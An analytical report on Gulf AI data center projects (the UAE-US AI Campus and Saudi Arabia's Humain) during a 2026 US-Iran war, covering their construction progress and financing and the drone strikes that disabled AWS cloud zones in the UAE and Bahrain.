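# The Gulf states' AI data center projects during the 2026 Iran war

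## The projects, the war and the September 2026 reports

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest data centers for artificial intelligence outside the United States. The UAE's main project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned size of 5 gigawatts. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, plans more than 6 gigawatts across the kingdom. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at American bases and allies around the Persian Gulf and damaged several Amazon data centers. In the first days of September, six months into the war, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported for Bloomberg in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that both countries were still pushing ahead. That claim is as much about the countries' intentions as about actual construction, and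 it helps to consider the two separately.

An AI data center is one or more very large buildings full of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for customers. Builders state a site's size in terms of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once and stays in place when the owner replaces old chips. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

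The published figures are ambiguous because a number in gigawatts may count only the electricity that the computers draw, or it may count the whole site, including cooling, which is always more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the official announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, promises "5GW of capacity for AI data centers" without specifying which measure it uses. Fattah and colleagues write of five gigawatts "of computing", which suggests the computers alone, though journalists use such phrases loosely. On either reading, the campus is enormous for a country of the UAE's size. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

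### The builders and the deals of May 2025

G42, an AI group, is in charge of the Abu Dhabi campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, so he shares responsibility for defending the campus. Khazna, a data center developer backed by G42, is building it, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX handles the financing. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM describes MGX as consolidating the nation's AI investments. In July 2026, MGX raised $49 billion for a fund for AI deals.

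Saudi Arabia has put most of the corresponding work into one company, Humain, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which invests state money. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) describes Humain preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions in new capital while the kingdom reins in its own spending. Humain's figure of more than 6 GW is a total for the whole country, so it is not directly comparable with Abu Dhabi's 5 GW, which is for a single campus. The largest Saudi sites are smaller than 5 GW and at an early stage. On 1 September 2026 the trade publication MEED reported that work had started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast (*Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026).

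Most of this began in one week in May 2025, when President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE with a delegation of business leaders. *Trump's Middle East AI data center push under threat from Iran conflict* (Liang) lists leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco, SoftBank, Microsoft, Amazon and Google among them. On 15 May Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's announcement described a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), which G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas power would supply it. The computing would go to hyperscalers (companies that run cloud computing on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and to other cloud providers that the two governments approved. Location was part of the selling point,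 because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE.

The first gigawatt of the campus has been called Stargate UAE, after Stargate, the joint venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank formed to build AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI announced the project in 2025, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42 as partners, and Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. Fattah and colleagues report that the campus has apparently stopped using the name for the first phase, though Reuters and others still use it. In this report, "Stargate UAE" refers only to the first of the campus's five gigawatts.

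The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and foreign buyers generally need a US government export licence. Under the deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, Reuters reports. The American television station KQ2 reports that Amazon, Nvidia and others formed multibillion-dollar partnerships with Saudi Arabia's Humain to build "AI factories", the industry's name for large AI data centers.

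Both governments want an industry that will outlast oil. On 26 February 2026, two days before the first strikes, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, published a paper by Soliman (2026) arguing that oil and gas will stay in the world's energy mix for the foreseeable future, but that the income and influence crude brings have already begun to shrink. On that view, AI is a hedge and perhaps a new basis for the same power. Data centers suit the plan because they turn land, fuel and state money, which the Gulf already has, into a service that foreigners will pay for. The two states promoted their abundant land and energy to AI developers and could more or less take safety for granted. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens, and called the war an "economic earthquake"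 for them.

### The war from February to December 2026

The opening attack on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The same day, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, began firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, according to *Timeline* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Many of those bases are in Gulf states. The fire also reached well beyond the bases, damaging Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed before the war.

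The first ceasefire, meant to last two weeks, came in early April. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) dates it to 7 April and Xinhua to 8 April, possibly because of the time difference between Washington and Tehran. Talks in Islamabad on 11 April failed, and the next day Trump announced a naval blockade of ships entering or leaving the strait. The ceasefire survived, and later in April the two sides extended it with no end date.

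The United States and Iran signed a broader deal, a memorandum of understanding, on 17 June according to ABC or 18 June according to Xinhua. It formalized the ceasefire, ended the American blockade, reopened the strait and gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a permanent settlement. The deal held poorly from the start. On 26 June American forces struck Iran after an alleged Iranian drone attack on a merchant ship, and on 28 June the IRGC fired at American facilities in Kuwait and Bahrain.

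The ceasefire collapsed in the second week of July, after attacks on three Qatari and Saudi tankers. American forces struck Iran on successive nights, Iran fired on American military sites in Gulf states, and on 8 July, at a NATO summit in Ankara, Trump declared the ceasefire over. Some accounts give the date as 10 July, because Trump repeated the declaration online that day. In that post, quoted in The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026), he also agreed to more talks, so diplomacy continued alongside the bombing. Exchanges of fire lasted until late July. During this round, the IRGC claimed missile strikes on Amazon's data centers in Bahrain.

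Another truce began in August. The National's *Trump halts Iran attacks and says new talks are on* (2026), published on 2 August, reported that Trump had halted the attacks after speaking with allies in the Middle East. The pause held for about four weeks and produced no settlement. The 60-day window closed on 17 August. By then the remaining talks concerned reopening the strait and lifting an American blockade, according to *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by WTOP News. So the blockade that the June memorandum had ended was back in force. The United States imposed new sanctions a week later.

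Fighting resumed on 30 August. American aircraft hit IRGC launchers on an Iranian island, and Iran fired at least eight ballistic missiles at American forces in Jordan. Xinhua's *U.S. forces launch fresh strikes on Iranian military targets* (2026) calls this the first known clash since late July. Larger American strikes followed on 1 September. AP's *Iran fires on its Gulf neighbors, retaliating for US military strikes* (2026) reports that Iran fired on American allies in the Gulf early on 2 September.

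The autumn changed little. Since February, anyone building in the Gulf has had to plan around a war that has paused at times but not ended. On 2 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke of indirect talks through mediators, which CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026) presented as a sign of progress. Five weeks later the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) for 7 December describe the two sides still trading strikes, though far less intensely than in March, and an American blockade of Iran's ports on the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. On 6 December an unidentified projectile struck a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast.

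### What Bloomberg reported, and on whose word

Fattah and colleagues published their report within days of the new strikes, which they mention. Their main finding about the UAE is that state-backed firms have continued work on the Abu Dhabi campus, after adding measures to protect workers at the peak of the war. They attribute this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They do not specify the measures, and the work may have "continued" more slowly than the builders had planned. The finding is still useful evidence because it concerns actual work at the site and comes from people who were not issuing a press statement.

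Khazna said on the record that it remained on track to deliver the first 200 MW of the campus in the fourth quarter of 2026. It did not specify whether that figure counts only the computers or the whole site. If it is measured the same way as the campus's planned capacity, 200 MW is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the 5 GW plan. Outsiders can check this commitment because it includes a date and a quantity. Khazna also said that recent events had caused no slowdown in "customer demand or confidence". That claim deserves much less weight, because a developer with space to fill would be unlikely to say otherwise during a war.

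There is less evidence for Humain's claim that its rollout is on track despite the war, because the report gives no Saudi milestone to check it against. The report, again citing unnamed people, adds that Humain plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers in the kingdom. Humain could still be on schedule, but the later stages of its 6 GW plan would depend partly on investors who have yet to commit. Hancock wrote the following week that Humain could find it difficult to put the projects in order and secure customers.

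The builders had already given similar reassurances before September. Earlier in 2026, G42 said that its "conviction has only deepened", and Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called Saudi Arabia's scale a strategic advantage, The Next Web reported. If the builders say the same thing through ceasefires and bombardments, readers can learn little from their statements about how the work is going.

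The American partners said less but were more specific. Amazon had announced up to 50 MW of capacity in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" by 2028, less than 1% of what Humain says it will build. Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi Arabia East cloud region would open to customers in November 2026. A cloud region is a group of data centers serving one area, usually divided into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to back each other up. An OpenAI spokesperson cited "good progress" in the UAE but declined to elaborate. Microsoft declined to comment on the UAE, Amazon pointed to its service health page, and neither government responded. Nobody in the article who controls an American company's budget says the war has left the company's Gulf plans unchanged.

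Fattah and colleagues write that partners such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia will face greater risk and expense as the war drags on. This is the reporters' own judgment, and a fair one given the damage to Amazon's sites. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who also invests in AI, expects the hyperscalers to hedge by spreading their data centers around the world. In his view, Gulf funds can pay for buildings and power, but without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could end up as "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

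But a week later, on 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW plan because of the war, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said that a network of sites around the country would probably replace the single campus. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned, but that the project's specifics were under "continuous review".

Both reports can be true, because they mostly concern different parts of the project. Bloomberg's evidence of continuing work concerns the first phase, which includes Khazna's 200 MW. Reuters' sources also expected that phase to go ahead, with some changes to protect it from air attack, but they said the location of the rest was still open. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a new master plan or how the changes would affect costs and timing. G42's reply is compatible with both reports, since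 crews can keep building the first gigawatt on schedule while the government reconsiders where to put the other four.

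## What has been built and what is only planned

Whether the builders are on schedule depends partly on what they count as capacity. A data center goes through about seven stages between its announcement and its first paying customer. Companies quote gigawatts at every stage, often without specifying which stage they mean.

A project counts as announced once a company or government has named a size for it, which can still be changed at almost no cost. It counts as financed once lenders or owners have committed money, usually for one part of the plan at a time. Construction starts when crews clear the land, and the site counts as built when the structure is up and its power and cooling equipment is installed. Engineers then commission the site by testing the power supply, cooling and backup systems, first separately and then together under load, because a fault that appears later could damage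 chips or cut off customers. After that the owner installs the chips, and the site can begin to serve customers and earn money. The stages overlap, since an owner can run computers in one hall while builders pour the foundations of the next.

"Going ahead" means something different at each stage of a project. An announced project is going ahead as long as nobody has cancelled it, and a financed one as long as the lenders have not withdrawn. A project under construction is going ahead if crews are working and deliveries are arriving, which can be partly checked by satellite. Once the building is finished, the project is going ahead if the owner will put chips in it. That is usually the largest decision, because the chips and the equipment around them can cost more than twice as much as the building.

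### The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus has an announced capacity of 5 GW, of which 1 GW is Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI and its partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce described a May 2025 ceremony as breaking ground on that gigawatt, and construction has since produced two buildings of about 100 MW each. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said in 2025 that the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining 4 GW. The war has since led the UAE government to reconsider where that capacity should go.

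Even these two buildings, 4% of the planned campus, are large by the UAE's current standards. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all the country's data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of about 340 MW. The guide also describes a 200 MW expansion that Khazna is building for Microsoft. This project is separate from the campus's first 200 MW.

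The campus figure probably counts only IT capacity, the power available to the computers. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, a summary of Khazna's announcement in December 2026, calls it "computing capacity". Khazna also seems to have counted this way before. Its 100 MW site in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai, has 20 halls with 5 MW of IT capacity each, according to S&P Global (2025).

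Crews began clearing land for the two buildings on the campus on 9 June 2025, less than a month after the ceremony, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's directory of large data centers. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* reported that by October, G42 had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times and the first mechanical systems had reached the site. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, described the work as the first of five phases and expected to finish the full gigawatt within three years, by about October 2028.

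G42's target for the first 200 MW was then 2026. In early December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, told a conference that the 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete.

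In mid-April, several weeks after the war began, AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Clears First Construction Milestone* (2026) still gave the third-quarter target. By early June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gave the date as "before the end of this year". In September, Khazna promised the fourth quarter and said the project was on track, although the earlier target had been the third quarter.

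*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that both buildings were complete. Telecompaper added that commissioning was just starting and that crews were mobilizing for the next phase. The buildings for the first 200 MW were therefore finished about three weeks before the quarter ended. Khazna has kept its promise if "deliver" meant handing over finished buildings, but if it meant computing power that a customer can use, the company still has to test the site and someone has to install the chips.

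### Whether the war caused the delay

Al Mubarak's target was the end of September at the latest, and Khazna announced the finished buildings about ten weeks later. The war may have caused the delay. The target moved between mid-April and early June, soon after the heaviest Iranian fire. During that period the builders added measures to protect workers, which can easily slow construction. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Abu Dhabi's main ports lie inside it. G42 had bought its long-lead equipment before the war, but only the first deliveries had arrived by October 2025. Any equipment still at sea in March would have needed another route.

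But Khazna was already running late before the war. It announced the Ajman site in October 2024 as the UAE's largest single-building data center (Alnaqbi, 2025, *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center*). Epoch AI calculates that Ajman has slipped by more than a year, to December 2026, which implies an original date no later than the end of November 2025. In October 2025, four months before the first strikes, S&P Global was already giving a date in the second half of 2026. At least seven months of the delay was therefore not caused by the war.

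Khazna is building the same kind of hall in Ajman, which makes that site a useful comparison. Its steel frame was already complete when MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported that the company was starting two more sites in Abu Dhabi, with a combined 60 MW due in August and December 2026. Nagraj's December coverage still described Khazna as "set to deliver" Ajman.

Epoch AI also arrives at a December date for the campus without referring to the war. In November 2025 its analysts judged that the two campus buildings were three to six months behind the one in Ajman but moving faster, so they expected all three to be ready at about the same time. However, the Ajman date they used may itself include some wartime delay, so this evidence is weaker than it appears.

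The war probably delayed construction somewhat, but nobody has published evidence that separates its effect from an ordinary overrun. A delay of one quarter is small for a project of this size, and much smaller than Khazna's peacetime delay at Ajman. The third-quarter target may also never have been realistic, since it came from the head of an investment fund speaking at a conference. Khazna still finished two large buildings during nine months of war, which supports Bloomberg's report that work had continued, at least for the first phase.

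### Epoch AI's estimates and the cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, company disclosures and data on chip supply. It last updated its entry for the site on 18 November 2026, but the newest satellite image in the entry dates from 16 November 2025, more than three months before the war. The image shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of others, and it is too old to show any damage from the war.

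Epoch AI currently lists 0 MW of power, no chips and no capital cost, and its larger figures are all projections. It expects the first two buildings to be operating on 1 December 2026, with 200 MW, computing power equal to about 253,000 H100 chips, and a capital cost of $7.6 billion. It expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, with the equivalent of about 2.02 million H100s and a capital cost of $37.9 billion.

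Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a yardstick, so 253,000 H100-equivalents does not mean 253,000 chips. The site will need fewer because newer chips each do more work. The two projections are also based on steady improvement in chips. The first 200 MW would provide about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The remaining 800 MW would add about 1.77 million, or 2,210 per megawatt, which is 75% more. The first 200 MW is therefore 20% of the gigawatt by power but only about 13% by computing.

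Epoch AI's first projection was slightly early, since Khazna was only starting to commission the buildings a week after the date given for their operation. The second, for the full gigawatt, now looks early too, because Khazna was only mobilizing for the next phase in December 2026. Epoch AI's most optimistic version assumed that work on eight more 100 MW buildings would start in December 2025 and take a year and a half for each, completing the gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Its median estimate of January 2028 allowed for staggered starts.

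The first two buildings took 18 months from land clearing to completion. If eight more began at once in January 2027 and took as long, they would be finished in mid-2028, before Al Naqbi's target of October 2028. A staggered start would quickly use up that margin. This estimate assumes that the next phase covers all 800 MW, which Khazna has not promised, and that no crews started other buildings after the last satellite image.

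Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, and Epoch AI's figure is about 26% higher. Both figures are for 1 GW, not the whole campus. Construction prices in Saudi Arabia suggest that both include the chips. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain is looking for a contractor to build 100 MW near Riyadh for an estimated $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt for engineering, equipment and construction. Reuters' total comes to $30 million per megawatt and Epoch AI's to about $38 million, far too much for buildings, power and cooling alone.

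The $7.9 billion gap between the two cost figures probably comes from different assumptions about the price and type of chips. Epoch AI's $37.9 billion is a modeled estimate that applies nearly the same cost per megawatt to the first 200 MW and to the whole gigawatt. The $30 billion figure is a round number that had circulated since at least April, when AI in Arabia used it. Neither is an audited cost, and $30 billion to $38 billion is a reasonable range.

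At the Saudi price, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi would account for about $2 billion of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 MW. The comparison is rough because the countries and designs differ, but it suggests that a builder can finish construction on time with most of the money still unspent, and that an investor who became nervous about the war at that point could still withhold it.

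### Humain's sites

Saudi Arabia's planned capacity is larger, but its project is at an earlier stage. Hancock reported in September that Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later the 2030 target had risen to 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The increase may reflect new funding or a different way of counting. Official data put the capacity of all data centers in the kingdom at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Even Humain's earlier 2030 target of 1.9 GW is about four times that 2026 total.

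Humain has confirmed very little capacity as running. On 1 September it launched an AI cloud service with 1.1 MW of operating capacity, which it plans to expand to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. This capacity has passed every stage, including gaining customers, but it is less than 0.02% of 6 GW. Humain reports that customers are using more than 90% of it. Middle East AI News takes this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply, but it is weak evidence for gigawatts of demand, because one large government user could nearly fill a cluster this small.

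Humain may have other computers running. In August 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had begun building its first data centers, in Riyadh and in Dammam on the Gulf coast, each with up to 100 MW at first, and that both would launch in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025)). The region was at war during that quarter, which has since ended, and there is no public confirmation that either site has opened. They could be running without an announcement, partly finished or badly late. The status of up to 200 MW of Saudi capacity, as much as the UAE has built at its campus, is therefore unknown.

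The clearest case of construction is at Oxagon, the industrial city of Neom, a huge state development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started work there on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. The 100 MW belongs to a first phase of 360 MW, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). MEED reports that the first 100 MW is due in 2028. It adds that under a February 2025 agreement, the first phase was to be 1.5 GW and operating by 2028, so the developers now promise about 7% of that capacity by the same year. Nothing links the reduction to the war.

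Oxagon's timetable has since improved a little. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt was trying in early September to cut its construction time sharply. In October the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW. The starting date given then was the fourth quarter of 2027, with the full 360 MW to follow in phases. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) describes the deal as Humain's first commercial milestone. The deal shows interest more than commitment, because a preliminary agreement is easier to leave than a lease.

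None of the Saudi sites with confirmed construction would match the 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi, but Humain plans a single 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh. It would cover 24 square kilometers and consist of six 1 GW plots, according to *Humain*, an entry in MEED Projects' database of construction projects. In May 2026 the entry listed progress as zero and the value as $47.9 billion. That value is about $8 million per megawatt, so it almost certainly excludes the chips. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Abu Dhabi, 6 GW would cost more than $225 billion.

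Work on Al-Saad has advanced since May. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain chose a contractor for the site's infrastructure in September. The arrangement is "early contractor involvement", in which the builder usually joins before the design is finished and helps settle the cost. In October Humain invited bids for the first 100 MW of data center, with an option to double it. The first 100 MW would be under 2% of the campus. The database gives November 2029 as the completion date, which is hard to reconcile with Humain's own target of 1.9 or 3 GW for the whole country by 2030.

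The Saudi announcements for Al-Saad and Oxagon alone add up to 7.5 GW, more than the 6.6 GW that Middle East AI News gives as Humain's target for 2034. Some of the Oxagon campus will presumably belong to DataVolt or others, and some of Al-Saad may come after 2034. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of new computing with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts that at about 27,000 chips, with the first installations due in the fourth quarter of 2026. The chips will quite possibly go into a building Humain has already announced, so the 84 MW may not add to the total.

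### Where Humain's money has come from

In August 2026 Humain and the Saudi technology company Al Moammar Information Systems expanded a joint data center project from 50 MW to 250 MW and raised the contract's value to $2.34 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Humain set out in September to raise $2.5 billion for this project. The money would go into a fund for the 250 MW, which could grow to 1 GW, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, 250 MW would cost about $9.5 billion, including chips, so the fund looks large enough to pay for the buildings but not much else.

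Humain planned to raise the money through both debt and shares, after approval from the Saudi market regulator. *Компанія із Саудівської Аравії залучить понад $2 млрд на розбудову інфраструктури ШІ* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA and relaying Bloomberg, reported that this step would take two to three months. By early December, three months after the first reports, no report of the fund closing had appeared. If the two to three months covered only the approval, Humain would be just starting to collect the money, so the fund has not necessarily failed. Still, the 250 MW has a contract but no confirmed outside investors.

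The money that did arrive in the autumn came from the Saudi state. On 8 November the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two loans. One, for up to $293.3 million, pays for chips for about 25 MW of computing. The other, for up to $373.3 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW of future capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). They are the first loans under a non-binding framework from January 2026, which outlined up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of AI data centers. It is unclear whether these are the same 250 MW as in the Al Moammar project.

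Humain has financed a gigawatt of power connections but less than a gigawatt of data centers. The prices suggest why. Infra is lending nearly $12 million per megawatt for chips and less than $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid, so it makes sense to secure the grid connection early, since it is cheap and will still be useful later, and to buy chips only as customers appear. Humain would want to do this in peacetime as well. Nexithon Technologies reads the split as a bet that power connections, not chips, will become scarce. That may be right, but the difference in price is a simpler explanation.

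The national oil company, Saudi Aramco, has also bought 49% of Humain, leaving the Public Investment Fund (PIF) with 51%. Arab News reports that the deal involves 9.9 billion riyals ($2.64 billion) in contributions for future investments, slightly more than Humain hoped to raise from its September fund. But the state owns most of Aramco, so the deal largely moves the burden of funding Humain from one part of the state to another. Kurt Davis Jr of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF wants its companies to draw less on the state, which was the reason for seeking outside investors.

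Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis pointed out that it would then be raising money from the public during construction, with most of the spending still ahead. The sums involved are far larger than anything Humain has raised. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion in project capital by 2030, including $32 billion in debt. That estimate assumes only around half of the announced capacity gets built.

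### Both countries by stage

The table puts each project at the furthest stage that a public source supports.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4.8 GW: the rest of the 5 GW campus (May 2025, U.S. Department of Commerce). Crews are mobilizing for the next phase (December 2026, Telecompaper) | More than 6 GW by 2034 (September 2026, Hancock). At Al-Saad, the first 100 MW is out to tender (October 2026, MEED). The 250 MW Al Moammar project has a contract (August 2026, Fortune) |
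| Financed | Amount committed unclear | Chips for about 25 MW, and grid connections for up to 1 GW (November 2026, Nexithon Technologies) |
| Under construction | 100 MW at Ajman, close to delivery (December 2026, Nagraj) | 100 MW at Oxagon (September 2026, MEED). Up to 200 MW in Riyadh and Dammam, present state unknown (August 2025, Reuters) |
| Built | 200 MW at the campus, with commissioning starting (December 2026, Telecompaper) | None confirmed beyond the 1.1 MW in service |
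| Commissioned | None confirmed at the campus | None confirmed beyond the 1.1 MW in service |
| Filled with chips | None at the campus (November 2026, Epoch AI) | None confirmed beyond the 1.1 MW in service |
| Serving customers | None at the campus (November 2026, Epoch AI) | 1.1 MW (September 2026, Ismail) |

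## What the attacks on data centers did

The data centers that Iran damaged are not in that table because they were in service before the war. They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing and storage to banks, government agencies and software companies. AWS had two cloud regions on the Persian Gulf, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. The UAE region lost two of its zones in less than a day, and the whole Bahrain region was down by early April. Neither region has recovered. According to The Stack, a technology news site, these appear to be the first physical attacks on a hyperscaler's data centers.

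### The strikes of March 2026

The fullest account is AWS's public status log (2026), where the company reports faults to customers. The log is a good source on which services failed and when, since thousands of customers could check this themselves, but it is weaker on causes because AWS chose how much to disclose.

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, the day after the war began, "objects" struck a data center in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. AWS first told customers only of a "localized power issue" and took about five hours to mention the objects. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published by Responsible Statecraft, puts the UAE strikes before dawn that day. AWS's time is more reliable because services in the zone began to fail in the afternoon.

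Two more zones failed at almost the same time the next morning, one in Bahrain and a second in the UAE. The UAE zone had lost power. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the Bahrain updates with readable times, shows AWS investigating errors there at 05:56 UTC. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a similar copy for the UAE, shows AWS investigating new errors in that region at 05:59.

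AWS attributed the failures to drones early on 3 March, about a day and a half after its first post. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE. In Bahrain, a drone had come down close enough to a third site to damage it. AWS has not published the time of the second UAE strike, so it is unclear whether that site failed immediately or hours later.

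### How the damage stopped the servers

A server needs uninterrupted power, cooling and network access, so a data center can stop working even when most of its computers are intact. AWS described several kinds of damage at the three sites, each of which can take servers out of service.

The impact caused structural damage to the buildings and disrupted power inside them. A broken cable or cooling pipe can stop servers several rooms from the point of impact, and smoke from a fire can corrode equipment the flames don't reach.

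At the first UAE site, the fire department shut off both the main power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. This cut power to the undamaged parts of the building too, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it.

The water used against the fires did further damage at some sites. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, drawing on internal reporting, reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers and that more were affected. Fire suppression systems flooded part of the site, and the cooling failed. A rack is a cabinet that can hold dozens of servers, and a large data center has hundreds or thousands of racks. If the figure is right, the drone and the fire probably destroyed only a small share of the computers, and the loss of power and cooling stopped many more.

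AWS lengthened its estimate of the repair time as it learned more. On 1 March it expected recovery to be "multiple hours away". On 2 March it expected repairs to take at least a day, and by 30 April it expected them to take several months. In September it concluded that it could not recover the data held only in the first zone. AWS made the early estimates before its staff could inspect the buildings properly, and it assumed then that the main problem was electrical.

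### Why the backups failed

Availability zones are meant to back each other up, and on the first day they did. Amazon's main storage service, S3, can survive the loss of an entire zone, and AWS reported that it kept working normally after the first strike. When a second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably save or retrieve data.

The UAE region lost two of its three zones, zones 2 and 3. Suppose a company kept two copies of its data, each in a different zone. It could still reach one copy if one was in zone 1, but it could reach neither if they were in zones 2 and 3. If customers had been spread evenly over the three possible pairs of zones, a third of them would have lost access to both copies.

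Many databases that keep three copies, one in each zone, accept changes only when a majority of the copies can agree on them. This rule prevents disconnected parts of a network from recording different balances for the same bank account. A database left with only its copy in zone 1 would therefore have stopped accepting changes, even if that copy was intact.

MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, warned on 2 March in its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that databases located only in the UAE region might be "fully unavailable". It suggested adding voting copies in another region. In its example, only one of a database's three copies was still working. Adding one copy would not be enough, because two working copies out of four are not a majority. Adding two would bring the total to three out of five, and the database could run again.

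The design relies on zones rarely failing together. If each zone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major failure on any given day, and the failures were unrelated, two particular zones would fail on the same day about once in a million days. Treating failures as unrelated is reasonable when planning for fires and power cuts, but not for a war, because an attacker with a reason to hit one zone has the same reason to hit another.

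*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by Christian (2026) of the research firm TeleGeography, attributes the failure to simultaneous strikes, but according to the AWS log, the two UAE zones went down more than 17 hours apart. In between, AWS advised customers to move to the region's other zones. Anyone who moved to zone 3 on Sunday had to move again on Monday. By then, nobody could start new machines in zone 1, although those already running there were mostly unaffected.

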